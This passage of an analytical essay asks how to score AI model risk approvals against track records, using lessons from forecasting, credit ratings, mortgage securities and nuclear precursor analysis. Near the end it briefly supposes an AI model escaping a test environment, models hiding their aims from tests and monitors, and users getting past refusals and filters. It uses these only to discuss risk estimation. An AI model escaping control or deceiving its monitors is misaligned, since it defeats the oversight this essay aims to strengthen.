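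The trial was small for such a rare outcome. The two percentages correspond to roughly five successes without AI and four with it. The true success rate with AI could have been 10%, though probably not 27%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more useful.

These results make it hard to score the forecasters who gave OpenAI's biological rating a 30% chance of rising. The rating did rise, and Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI had called its rating a precaution, and novices in the trial got no measurable benefit from that summer's models. If the question had been about the trial's result instead of the rating, 30% might have been too high. An approver's decision is convenient to forecast because it has a date and a public record, but it may not match the actual danger.

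### Whether skill carries over to rare disasters

Some evidence suggests that good forecasters stay good on unfamiliar questions. The Good Judgment Project's questions covered many subjects, and the same people tended to do well throughout. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters came closest to the results, and virologists were furthest away, although they knew much more about the work. The groups were small, though, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result.

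The evidence is weaker for disasters. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk, and those with good and bad records gave similar ranges of answers about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Nobody knows the right answers, so this doesn't show that accurate forecasters are bad at judging such risks. But a company couldn't have settled a disagreement about catastrophic risk by checking whose short-range record was better.

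The laboratory trial shows a similar pattern. The people who predicted its result most accurately gave a median chance of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for everyone. This difference is small compared with the spread of all the answers, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the result, few people changed their estimates by much. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged.

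Good calibration on average can also hide errors in the subjects that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Forecasts matched the observed frequencies well overall but had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration between them. It also describes the long-established tendency of people in betting markets to overestimate long shots. Someone who is accurate at 30% and 70% may therefore be consistently too high or too low at 1%.

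Feedback probably explains much of this. A weather forecaster gets dozens of chances a year to learn the difference between 30% and 50%, but nobody has had that kind of practice in telling a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe from a 1% chance. Some habits that help with common events, such as starting from a base rate or averaging several people's estimates, seem likely to help with rare ones too. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, though that gain was also on questions with quick answers.

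One partial solution is to score forecasts of events earlier on the path to a disaster. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, forecasters raised their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently considered the trial relevant, and such trials produce results in months. But a forecaster could predict every trial correctly and still be wrong about how often a capable novice would try to cause an epidemic.

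AI systems may soon provide many more forecasts to study. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how its performance declines on other kinds of questions. An excellent record on elections would leave the same doubts about an AI system's forecasts of catastrophes as about a human's.

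### Judging forecasters by results or by method

Forecasters can be judged by their results or by how carefully they work. The second approach is appealing for rare disasters, because results are slow to arrive. The Good Judgment Project's researchers tested both approaches in the tournament's fourth season, from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

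The researchers gave everyone the same 90-minute training, then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. The first group was accountable only for accuracy, the second only for method, and the third for both equally. Half of the method score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of how useful each written explanation was.

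| What people answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and method equally | 0.30 |
| Method | 0.33 |

These scores use a 0-to-2 version of the Brier scale, so they are about twice as high as on the usual scale. The group judged on accuracy did better than the group judged on method, and its advantage grew over the season. Differences between individuals were smaller, and one of the two measures of accuracy showed no overall difference.

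A fourth group wasn't held accountable for anything and scored 0.41. The comparison with this group is less reliable because the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random and its members had received no training. Training probably wasn't the main reason for the difference, since trained and untrained people did about equally well in a separate comparison when they were held accountable for accuracy.

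Judging people on good habits didn't produce the best forecasts, which is odd because in all three groups, people who reported using the recommended methods more often were also more accurate. The researchers suggest that following the guidelines discouraged people from trying other approaches, whereas people judged on accuracy could keep whatever worked. A better set of guidelines might have changed the result.

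Judging people on method did make their explanations more persuasive. Their explanations led readers to change a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for people judged only on accuracy. About 85% of those changes improved the forecast, whichever group had written the explanation. People judged on both method and accuracy were nearly as persuasive, at 9.9%, and individually they were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone.

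Participants judged on accuracy had about three results a month to learn from. An AI approver would get far fewer, so the experiment is weak evidence for judging approvers mainly by outcomes. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their judgment on politically charged tasks or on tasks where chance played a large part, and sometimes made it worse.

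## Credit ratings and the published record of defaults

Most of the forecasters in these tournaments and studies gave numbers, which made their forecasts easy to score. Credit rating agencies instead use grades to rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, much as AI companies label a risk "low" or "very low". Unlike AI companies, the agencies publish how often borrowers in each grade failed to pay.

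S&P Global Ratings, one of the largest agencies, uses a scale that runs from AAA for the safest borrowers down to C. Investors call grades of BBB- and above "investment grade" and the rest "speculative grade". At the start of 2024, S&P had grades on 6,815 companies worldwide.

### How an agency builds a default table

The agency first has to define a default. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), which covers the years up to 2024, counts a company as defaulting if it misses a payment, goes bankrupt or makes a distressed exchange, in which lenders accept much less than they were promised. Distressed exchanges made up 59% of the 145 defaults in 2024, so a definition that excluded them would have counted only 59 defaults.

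S&P then groups companies by the grade they hold on 1 January of each year. It calls each group a static pool, because companies can't join or leave it later. It follows every pool for up to 15 years and averages the results across all the pools since 1981.

S&P gives the example of a company that gets a BB rating in mid-1986 and drops to B in 1988. S&P withdraws the rating in 1990, and the company defaults in 1993. The company belongs to the 1987 and 1988 pools as a BB and to the 1989 and 1990 pools as a B, and its default counts in all four. The default falls in the fourth year of the 1990 pool and the seventh year of the 1987 pool.

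The rule for withdrawn ratings matters because withdrawals are common. Of the 23,831 companies in the study, 3,556 defaulted and 13,432 lost their ratings for other reasons. Many had repaid their debts or merged with another company, but some were in trouble and had stopped giving S&P information. In 2024 S&P withdrew the ratings of 14% of companies in its lowest category, compared with under 2% of those rated A. If S&P dropped companies from the record when it withdrew their ratings, the riskiest grades would look safer than they are. It therefore tries to keep tracking them and counts any later default against the grade they held when the pool began. An AI company could likewise keep a retired model in its records, so that replacing the model wouldn't erase the original risk judgment.

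To get a rate for several years, S&P multiplies the shares of companies that survived each year. On average, 3.5% of speculative-grade companies default in the first year, 3.4% of the survivors in the second and 3.0% of the remaining survivors in the third:

Three-year default rate = 1 − (0.965 × 0.966 × 0.970) ≈ 9.6%

### Reading the table

These are S&P's average default rates for companies from 1981 to 2024.

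| Grade at the start | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

Of 10,000 companies rated BBB, about 14 would default within a year and 286 within ten years. A company rated B is about 21 times as likely as one rated BBB to default in the first year. Lower-rated companies default more often except at the top of the scale, where AAA companies defaulted slightly more often over five years than AA companies. S&P attributes oddities like this to small samples.

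The longer periods are a harder test of the original judgment. S&P rated Adler Group, a property company in Luxembourg, BBB- three years before it defaulted in April 2023, but had lowered the rating to B- by one year before the default. The one-year figures therefore count Adler as a default by a company that S&P already considered risky. The five-year figures also count the default against the earlier investment-grade rating.

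The default rate for a given rating varies widely around its average from year to year. Only 0.25% of companies rated B defaulted in 2007, but 10.87% did in 2009. In 2002, 0.99% of BBB companies defaulted, a higher rate than that of B companies in 2007. A reader who took "B" to mean a 3% chance of default within a year would have greatly overestimated the risk in 2007 and greatly underestimated it in 2009.

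Even long-run average default rates change from one S&P study to the next. Sheridan (2026), in *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*, gives a five-year default rate for BBB- companies of 2.31% in the 2025 study, down from 3.44% in the 2019 study. S&P corrects its whole database back to 1980 with each new study, and warns that pools in different editions can't be compared.

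S&P measures discrimination with the Gini ratio. To calculate it, S&P ranks companies from the lowest grade to the highest and checks how many defaults come from the low end. The ratio is 0% if the grades are no better than chance and 100% if all the defaults come from the lowest-rated companies. S&P's average is 82.9% over one year and 69.2% over seven. Speculative-grade companies held 41% of the ratings but accounted for 97% of the defaults within a year.

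The Gini ratio doesn't measure calibration, since it would hardly have changed if twice as many companies had defaulted in every grade. The ratings also tend to be least informative when defaults are common and investors most need them. The ratio tends to fall at those times because highly rated companies can deteriorate quickly.

Comparing agencies is harder than checking one. KBRA, a smaller agency, found that its speculative-grade ratings had nearly 18 times the ten-year default rate of its investment-grade ratings (KBRA, 2026). The same ratio in S&P's table is about 11. But KBRA's data begin in 2011, after the financial crisis, and the two agencies rate different borrowers, so the higher ratio doesn't show that KBRA is better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones.

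### The rules on disclosure

Agencies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must file performance statistics every year in a standard format. Egan-Jones' *Credit Ratings Performance Statistics* (2025), for instance, has tables for one, three and ten years, with separate columns for borrowers that defaulted, paid off their debt or had their rating withdrawn for another reason. Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Credit ratings performance measurement statistics* (2025) uses the same template. However, a standard format can't make up for small samples. One of the Egan-Jones tables starts with a single AAA rating, two AA+ ratings and four AA ratings.

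The agencies must also publish the history of individual ratings, free and in machine-readable form. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Disclosure requirements*, they must list the date of each first rating, upgrade, downgrade and withdrawal, and update the file at least monthly. They may hold back a rating action for 12 months if the borrower paid for the rating and for 24 months if it didn't. Outsiders can use these files to build their own default tables instead of relying on the agencies'. According to the SEC's *Rating History Files Publication Guide*, the requirement covers only ratings that were outstanding in June 2012 or issued later, so it excludes many of the ratings that failed in the financial crisis.

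With each new rating, an agency must publish a form that explains the judgment. Among other things, the form has to include:

- the version of the method used and the limits of the historical data
- the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they were false
- the expected probability of default and the expected loss
- who paid for the rating
- a signed statement from the person responsible for it

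AI companies could benefit from copying the list of five assumptions. If Anthropic had published one with its February 2026 weapons rating, the list would probably have included the assumption that its filters ran on all traffic, and someone might then have checked whether they did.

In the European Union, agencies send their ratings data to the markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority. The regulator set up a public repository called CEREP, where anyone can look up an agency's default rates and rating changes for a chosen period. The regulator calculates these statistics itself, in the same way for every agency, so an agency can't choose the method that makes its ratings look best.

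### Mortgage securities before 2008

The agencies had decades of default data on companies when they began to rate large numbers of mortgage-backed securities, which give investors a share of the payments on thousands of home loans. Banks divided each pool of loans into layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layer could get an AAA rating even if many of the borrowers were risky. Banks then combined middle layers from many pools into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), divided those into layers too, and got AAA ratings for much of the result.

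The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Only six private-sector companies in the United States held that grade in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade in 2006.

A US Senate subcommittee published its own investigation the same year, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. It noted that AAA investments had traditionally had less than a 1% chance of default. But the agencies later cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to below investment grade. (Subprime loans go to borrowers with poor credit.)

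These figures count downgrades, not defaults, so they can't be compared directly with the default table. Nate Silver makes a closer comparison in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). S&P had estimated a 0.12% chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years, but about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

Ordinary mortgage securities did much better than CDOs. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that those rated AAA had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. Most of the AAA ratings from 2006 therefore look wrong if judged by downgrades but might look roughly right if judged by money lost, while the CDO ratings look terrible by both measures.

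Company ratings remained reliable through the same crisis. No company rated AAA at the start of 2008 or 2009 defaulted that year, and the default rate for companies rated A peaked at 0.38%.

### Why a good record didn't carry over

The AAA rating's reputation came mostly from its record with companies and governments, and investors extended that trust to a product with almost no history. Most of the available data on mortgages came from years of rising house prices and from borrowers with better credit. According to the Commission, Moody's had no model designed for subprime loans until late 2006, by which time it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. A long record of approving AI models has the same weakness if the next model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

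Errors in the ratings were also correlated. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If the loans fail independently, the chance of such a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose house prices have a one in ten chance of falling, and each loan has a 32% chance of default if they fall and 2% if they don't. The average is still 5%, but the top layer now has about a one in ten chance of losing money. Someone who had seen only years of rising prices could not have told the two cases apart.

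CDOs made this worse. The agencies rated them using their own earlier ratings of the mortgage securities inside, so one wrong assumption about house prices affected both sets of ratings. Thousands of AAA ratings depended largely on the same judgment about the housing market. S&P Global now counts only one originally AAA-rated security per deal in its default record for such products, which at least keeps one bad deal from counting several times.

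Companies' ratings can share errors too, on a smaller scale. S&P recorded two investment-grade defaults in 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and its parent company, and both came from the same bank failure. Approvals at an AI company would often be linked in this way. Anthropic's missing filters affected every model available through its feedback platforms, so a reviewer who counted each model's approval as a separate mistake would count one mistake several times.

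Both investigations also blamed the way agencies earn their money. The bank selling a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, and could go to a competitor if it expected a lower grade. The Senate subcommittee reported that the three largest agencies doubled their combined revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year. But companies also pay for their own ratings, and those held up much better, so fees can't be the whole explanation. Fees may have done more damage to mortgage ratings because a few banks brought in so much of that business, and because the securities were new, which left more room for generous assumptions. Most AI approvers are in a similar position, because they work for the company that wants to release the model.

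The Senate subcommittee also found that S&P and Moody's had updated their mortgage models by 2006 but didn't use the new versions to retest securities they had already rated. In July 2007 they suddenly began downgrading these securities by the hundred, which the subcommittee thought might have done more than any other single event to set off the crisis. Retesting in 2006 would have warned investors earlier, though it wouldn't have improved the loans. This re-review would have applied a new method to old ratings, whereas the FDA's 18-month reviews mostly repeated work that staff were already doing.

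### Ranking risk without promising a frequency

The agencies reply that a rating is not a probability of default. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines its ratings as "statements of opinion", not statements of fact. In its default study, S&P adds that the ratings rank borrowers by risk and "do not imply a specific probability of default", though many people use the study to estimate one.

The company data support this defence. The default rate for B companies has ranged from 0.25% to 13.84% a year, so an agency could not honestly promise a fixed rate for that grade. But on average, B companies have defaulted far more often than BBB companies.

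The defence works less well for mortgage securities. AAA-rated CDOs turned out much riskier than BBB-rated companies, so the ranking also failed across the two products. The agencies could answer that grades only rank products of the same kind, but then they would be little help to an investor choosing between a CDO and a company's bond. S&P had also used explicit default probabilities to rate CDOs, which makes it harder to argue that the grades had nothing to do with default frequency.

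An AI company could defend a rating of "low" in the same way, by pointing out that the models it rated "very low" caused less trouble. That would be some evidence that its approvers can tell riskier models from safer ones, but the decision to release a model depends on how large its risk is, and the least dangerous of several models may still be too dangerous to release.

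## Nuclear power's use of near misses to test accident estimates

Borrowers default often enough for credit rating agencies to check their grades by counting defaults, but serious nuclear accidents are so rare that most reactors will never have one. Nuclear regulators therefore check their accident estimates partly by studying precursors, events that complete part of the path to a serious accident without reaching it.

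### The 1975 estimate and its error bars

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If all the cooling systems fail, the core can melt and release large amounts of radioactivity. The US government commissioned a study of this risk in 1972. By the time the study ended, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) without such an accident. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only accident rates above about one per 67 reactor-years.

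The study team, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, therefore had to calculate the risk, which nobody had done for a whole reactor. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, quotes the doubts of Hanauer, an early supporter of the study: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers often have data on pumps and valves even when a whole system has never failed, so they can estimate the chance of each branch and multiply those chances along the path to a melted core.

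The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one core melt every 200 years across 100 reactors. The study gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction.

The NRC then asked a panel that included past critics and defenders of the study to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method but couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", but couldn't say by how much. The study had too little data and some poor statistics, and it mishandled common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. These failures could make the true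 risk higher than the estimate, while operators' ability to improvise in an emergency could make it lower.

Industry reviewers also thought the error bars were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the error bars were probably too narrow by a factor of 13 and that the average risk estimate was probably 12 times too high.

Lewis and colleagues also endorsed using the same diagrams to analyse precursors. In March 1979, six months after their report, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal water supply, a relief valve stuck open, and the core suffered severe damage. The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that June.

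### From a failed generator to a probability

The programme uses the reports that plant operators must send the NRC when certain things go wrong. Analysts pick out the reports that might matter and enter the failed equipment in a model of the plant. They then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

Suppose an invented plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average. Its core is damaged only if three safeguards then fail.

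| Safeguard | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| Emergency generators | 2% |
| Steam-driven backup pump | 5% |
| Last-resort cooling by the operators | 10% |

If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage after a power loss is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 10,000. Power losses happen at a rate of 0.05 a year, so the plant's yearly risk from them is one in 200,000.

One night a storm cuts the power and the generators don't start, but the backup pump works. The analysts change the generators' chance of failure to 100% and keep the other two figures at 5% and 10%. The chance of core damage, given what happened, is then 1 × 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 200.

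The analysts can also score a fault found when nothing else is wrong. For example, a test might show that the generators had been broken for 73 days, during which the chance of a power loss was about 1%. Multiplying that by the one in 200 gives a risk of one in 20,000, almost all of it due to the fault. Under NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a fault like this is a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the chance of core damage. The agency calls an event "significant" at one in 1,000.

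Suppose a fleet of these plants runs for 1,000 reactor-years. If the original estimate is right, the plants should lose power about 50 times, and the generators should fail in one of those cases. If the generators fail in five cases, the plants are about five times as dangerous as estimated, and their owners can find this out before any core is damaged. But this tests only the generators. If the 5% and 10% figures for the other safeguards are wrong, the analysts will repeat the error in every event they score.

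### What the events of 1969 to 1979 implied

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) carried out the first full study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They started with about 19,400 event reports, examined 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors. In 52 of these, the chance of severe core damage had been at least about one in 1,000. They added up the risk and divided it by the 432 reactor-years that the plants had run, which gave between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. This is 34 to 90 times the core-melt rate in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Both analysts worked for Science Applications, which had called that rate probably too high.

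About half of the new estimate came from Three Mile Island. Most of the rest came from a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco, where a mishap with a light bulb cut power to some of the instruments.

The two studies also measured different things. Duke Power, a utility, pointed out that severe core damage is roughly ten times as common as a core melt. If the 1975 estimate for melts was right, the chance of at least one melt in 432 reactor-years was about 2%. At that ratio, the chance of at least one accident with severe core damage over the same period was about 19%. Three Mile Island is therefore strong evidence against the 1975 estimate if it counts as a melt, but weak evidence if it counts only as severe damage.

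The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, recalculated the most important events and concluded that the precursor figures were about 30 times too high. It argued that the analysts had left out equipment that could have helped, included irrelevant failures, and underestimated how well operators could cope. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), the NRC research director's account of the dispute, shows how much the two teams differed on the same events.

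| Event | Minarick and Kukielka's chance of severe core damage | INPO's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry fire | 39% | 0.36% |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure | 25% | 0.036% |

INPO's figure is lower by a factor of about 100 for the fire and about 700 for the instrument failure. Much of the disagreement was about repairs. Minarick and Kukielka multiplied each failure by 0.1 if staff could easily fix it from the control room, 0.5 if somebody had to go to the equipment, and 1 if nobody could fix it in time. According to ACRS (1983), minutes from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, INPO reduced some of the 1s to as little as 0.01. Engineers can argue about these numbers, but they can't look up the right one in any record of the event.

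INPO made questionable choices of its own. It averaged the Three Mile Island accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of experience worldwide without looking for precursors in the extra years. It also gave plants credit for improvements they had made after the accident, although Minarick and Kukielka were estimating the risk before those improvements.

The original method had a flaw too, because it counted some risk twice. In the invented fleet, the generators start in 49 of the 50 power losses and fail in one. The failure scores 0.005, which is already the correct total for all 50 events (50 × 0.0001). If the analysts also add 0.0001 for each of the 49 successful starts, as though the generators might still have failed, they get 0.0099. Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged that their estimate might be up to three times too high, and some NRC staff thought the overcounting could be worse.

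Minogue's memo makes it possible to compare the competing estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study*, core melt only | 0.5 |
| Minarick and Kukielka, 1969–1979 events | 17–45 |
| The same, revised after outside reviews | 13–35 |
| INPO's assumptions, 1969–1979 events | 7.6 |
| Average of published risk studies of individual plants | about 3 |
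| Preliminary result for 1980–1981 events | 2.5 |

Even with INPO's assumptions, the events of the 1970s implied a core-melt rate about 15 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s 1975 estimate, or perhaps one and a half times after allowing for Duke Power's point. The estimate may therefore have been roughly right or much too low, which supports Lewis and colleagues' verdict on the study's error bars. The lower figure for 1980–1981 fits with the safety improvements after Three Mile Island, but Minogue was cautious about calling it a trend because only eight events in those years scored above one in 1,000.

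Minogue trusted the method most for identifying the most dangerous events and least for estimating how often cores would be damaged. Estimating each further step towards an accident depends more on calculation and less on observation. The estimates of individual steps were less controversial, and many of the failure rates that Minarick and Kukielka found for single systems were within a factor of ten of those in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

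### A past approval that ended without an accident

In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a shutdown, although the agency knew that such plants could have cracked tubes and corrosion. The plant shut down in February 2002, and in March its owner, FirstEnergy, found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel.

Resilience's *$600M Damage to Ohio Nuclear Reactor*, a reposted news story, reports that the NRC's precursor analysts put the chance of a meltdown at the Ohio reactor during the year before the shutdown at six in 1,000. That is well above the agency's own threshold for a significant precursor. Because no meltdown occurred, someone scoring the NRC by outcomes would have counted its decision as a success.

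The figure isn't a direct score for the approval because it covers a whole year, and the NRC made its decision near the end of that year. It also includes faults that engineers found only after the shutdown, such as an undersized sump that debris could have clogged in an accident, cutting off water to the cooling pumps.

GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the decision and found that the NRC's risk estimate at the time was flawed and too low, and that the agency had generally not documented how it applied its guidance. NRC (2004) replied that GAO was wrong to say the estimate had exceeded the levels the agency normally accepts. The NRC also noted that the Justice Department was investigating whether FirstEnergy had given the agency complete and accurate information. If FirstEnergy misled the NRC, the approvers relied on a false premise that they may have had no good way to check. The NRC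 was itself at fault for the missing documentation, which made it harder to tell whether the approvers had used poor judgment or been given bad information.

### Recent counts

The programme still runs. In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports, and its staff analysed 24 of them as possible precursors. Nine qualified, and an inspection found a tenth (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The total for 2015–2024 was 74, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* (Forester) lists 109 for 1982 and 1983 alone.

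The rate of precursors showed no significant trend within the last decade, which Hunter takes as a sign that the plants' safety work and the NRC's oversight remain effective. That is plausible, but the number of precursors is a crude measure of danger. Two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. If one of them had gone slightly differently, the decade's total risk would have been quite different with the same number of events. The number of event reports is also near a record low, which could mean that less is going wrong or that operators are reporting less of it.

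The programme keeps its risk estimates separate from blame. After an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant, NRC reviewers found only a minor violation, which they couldn't directly link to the failure. The analysts still counted the failure as a precursor for both of the plant's reactors, because the danger was the same whether or not anyone was at fault.

### What the method depends on

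Precursor analysis needs a steady supply of near-miss reports, and federal rules help provide it by requiring American plants to report many failures that hurt nobody. An operator who reports a broken pump is therefore only doing what all operators must do.

Analysts can also miss a significant event because the report lacks the necessary details. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, in an event much like the later accident at Three Mile Island. Minarick told the advisory committee that the study had failed to flag it as significant because the operator's report gave too little information about the emergency cooling. Analysts can also overlook reports. When the Oak Ridge team re-read a tenth of its 19,400 reports, it found four more potential precursors, and estimated from this that it had originally caught 83% of the potential precursors.

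The analysts must agree on how an accident would unfold. In one case, they misunderstood the cooling equipment at the small La Crosse plant. Correcting the mistake cut the estimated chance of core damage in one event from 1.8% to about 0.012%, a factor of 150.

Analysts estimating accident risk also need to know whether one failure makes others more likely. In February 1973, after an ice storm at the Maine Yankee plant, ice on the valve stems kept one emergency pump's valve shut and stopped another valve from opening fully. Because ice caused both failures, multiplying the valves' separate failure rates would understate the risk of both failing together.

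Finally, the plants have to stay similar for long enough to pool their events. Minarick and Kukielka could pool eleven years because reactors and their rules had changed fairly little. Minogue warned against applying the result to later years, since plants changed their equipment, training and procedures after Three Mile Island.

### Whether AI incidents can serve as precursors

AI companies have had many events that look like precursors to a catastrophe, including the period when Anthropic's biological filters were off for some of its traffic. But there is no agreed model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, so analysts can't work out how close any of these events came to one.

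Suppose an AI model escapes from a test environment and staff stop it the same day. One analyst thinks there was a 10% chance that monitoring would have missed it, a 1% chance that staff would then have been unable to shut it down, and a 1% chance that it would then have caused a disaster. Another puts the three figures at 50%, 20% and 30%. The first analyst's overall estimate is a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, and the second's is 3%, which is 3,000 times as high. The Oak Ridge and INPO teams differed by a factor of 700 over Rancho Seco even though they were analysing a real machine with known parts, and the AI analysts would have even less evidence to settle their disagreement.

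AI safeguards are also less likely than a reactor's valves to fail independently, because the same person or model may try to defeat several of them. A person who has talked a model out of one refusal will probably try to get past the next filter as well. A model that can hide its aims during a test might also hide them from the system that monitors it later.

The models and safeguards also change within months, so a company might never collect the equivalent of 432 comparable reactor-years. It would first have to decide what to count as exposure, such as months of use, conversations or tasks that an agent completed.

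Precursor analysis is more promising for the misuse of a model to make a known weapon than for a model that turns against its developers. Experts could probably agree on many of the steps in misuse, because a person has to get access to the model, get past its filters, receive useful help and then succeed in a laboratory. But they disagree about whether some of the steps by which a model would turn against its developers are even possible. Anthropic's division of sabotage risk into eight pathways is a start, but it doesn't include failure rates.

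Companies could still use precursors in the way Minogue trusted most, to decide which events deserve attention. If a rule made them report every failed safeguard, how long it was down, and what else was still working, reviewers would have the necessary facts without calculating the chance of a catastrophe. They could rank an incident in which three of four safeguards failed above an incident in which only one did, at least when the safeguards are similarly strong.

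Companies can also test a single step in the path to an accident. If an approval assumed that a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and later tests of the same filter show that it misses 10%, the approvers underestimated the miss rate by a factor of ten. Reviewers can establish this without agreeing on the rest of the path, just as a nuclear operator can learn that its generators are unreliable without knowing exactly how a core would melt.

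## How many past decisions it takes to learn anything

Nuclear analysts turned to near misses because reactors had run for too few years to show how often their cores melt. Before an AI lab reviews its past approvals, it can calculate whether it has enough of them to learn anything.

A hypothetical lab made 40 judgments of low risk, all more than a year ago. In each case, the lab estimated a 2% chance of a defined safety event within twelve months. If those estimates were right, the lab should have expected 0.8 events in total, with a 45% chance of seeing none.

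### A record with no events

Suppose the lab saw none. If the true rate is p and the calls are independent, the chance of no events in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 calls, the bound is 7.2%. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce a record this clean less than one time in twenty. The lab's perfect record is therefore compatible with a risk more than three times what its approvers stated.

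Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to doctors in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths.

| Calls without an event | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Time needed at 40 calls a year |
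|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 months |
| 40 | 7.2% | 1 year |
| 149 | 2% | 4 years |
| 299 | 1% | 7 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 75 years |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% | 750 years |

No lab will ever support a claim of 1 in 10,000 by counting its approvals.

The bound uses only the count, and some statisticians object to that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should combine the count with whatever else they know, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose one reviewer's other evidence is equivalent to seeing one event in 50 earlier calls, and a more worried colleague's is equivalent to one in 10. Adding 40 calls with no event changes their estimates to 1 in 90 and 1 in 50, which narrows the gap between them from a factor of five to less than a factor of two. But a reviewer who starts at 1 in 10,000 ends at 1 in 10,040, so the same 40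 calls barely change that estimate.

### A record with three events

If the true rate is 2%, the chance of three or more events in 40 calls is about 4.6%. If the true rate is 10%, it is about 78%. A regulator could investigate any panel with at least three events. This rule would catch most panels that estimate 2% when the true rate is 10%, but only about a third of those whose true rate is 5%. If 20 panels had all correctly estimated 2%, there would still be a 61% chance that the rule would flag at least one of them.

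Three events in 40 decisions give an estimated rate of 7.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 20%, which barely includes the panel's own figure. This is a good reason to review the files, but weak grounds for replacing the panel.

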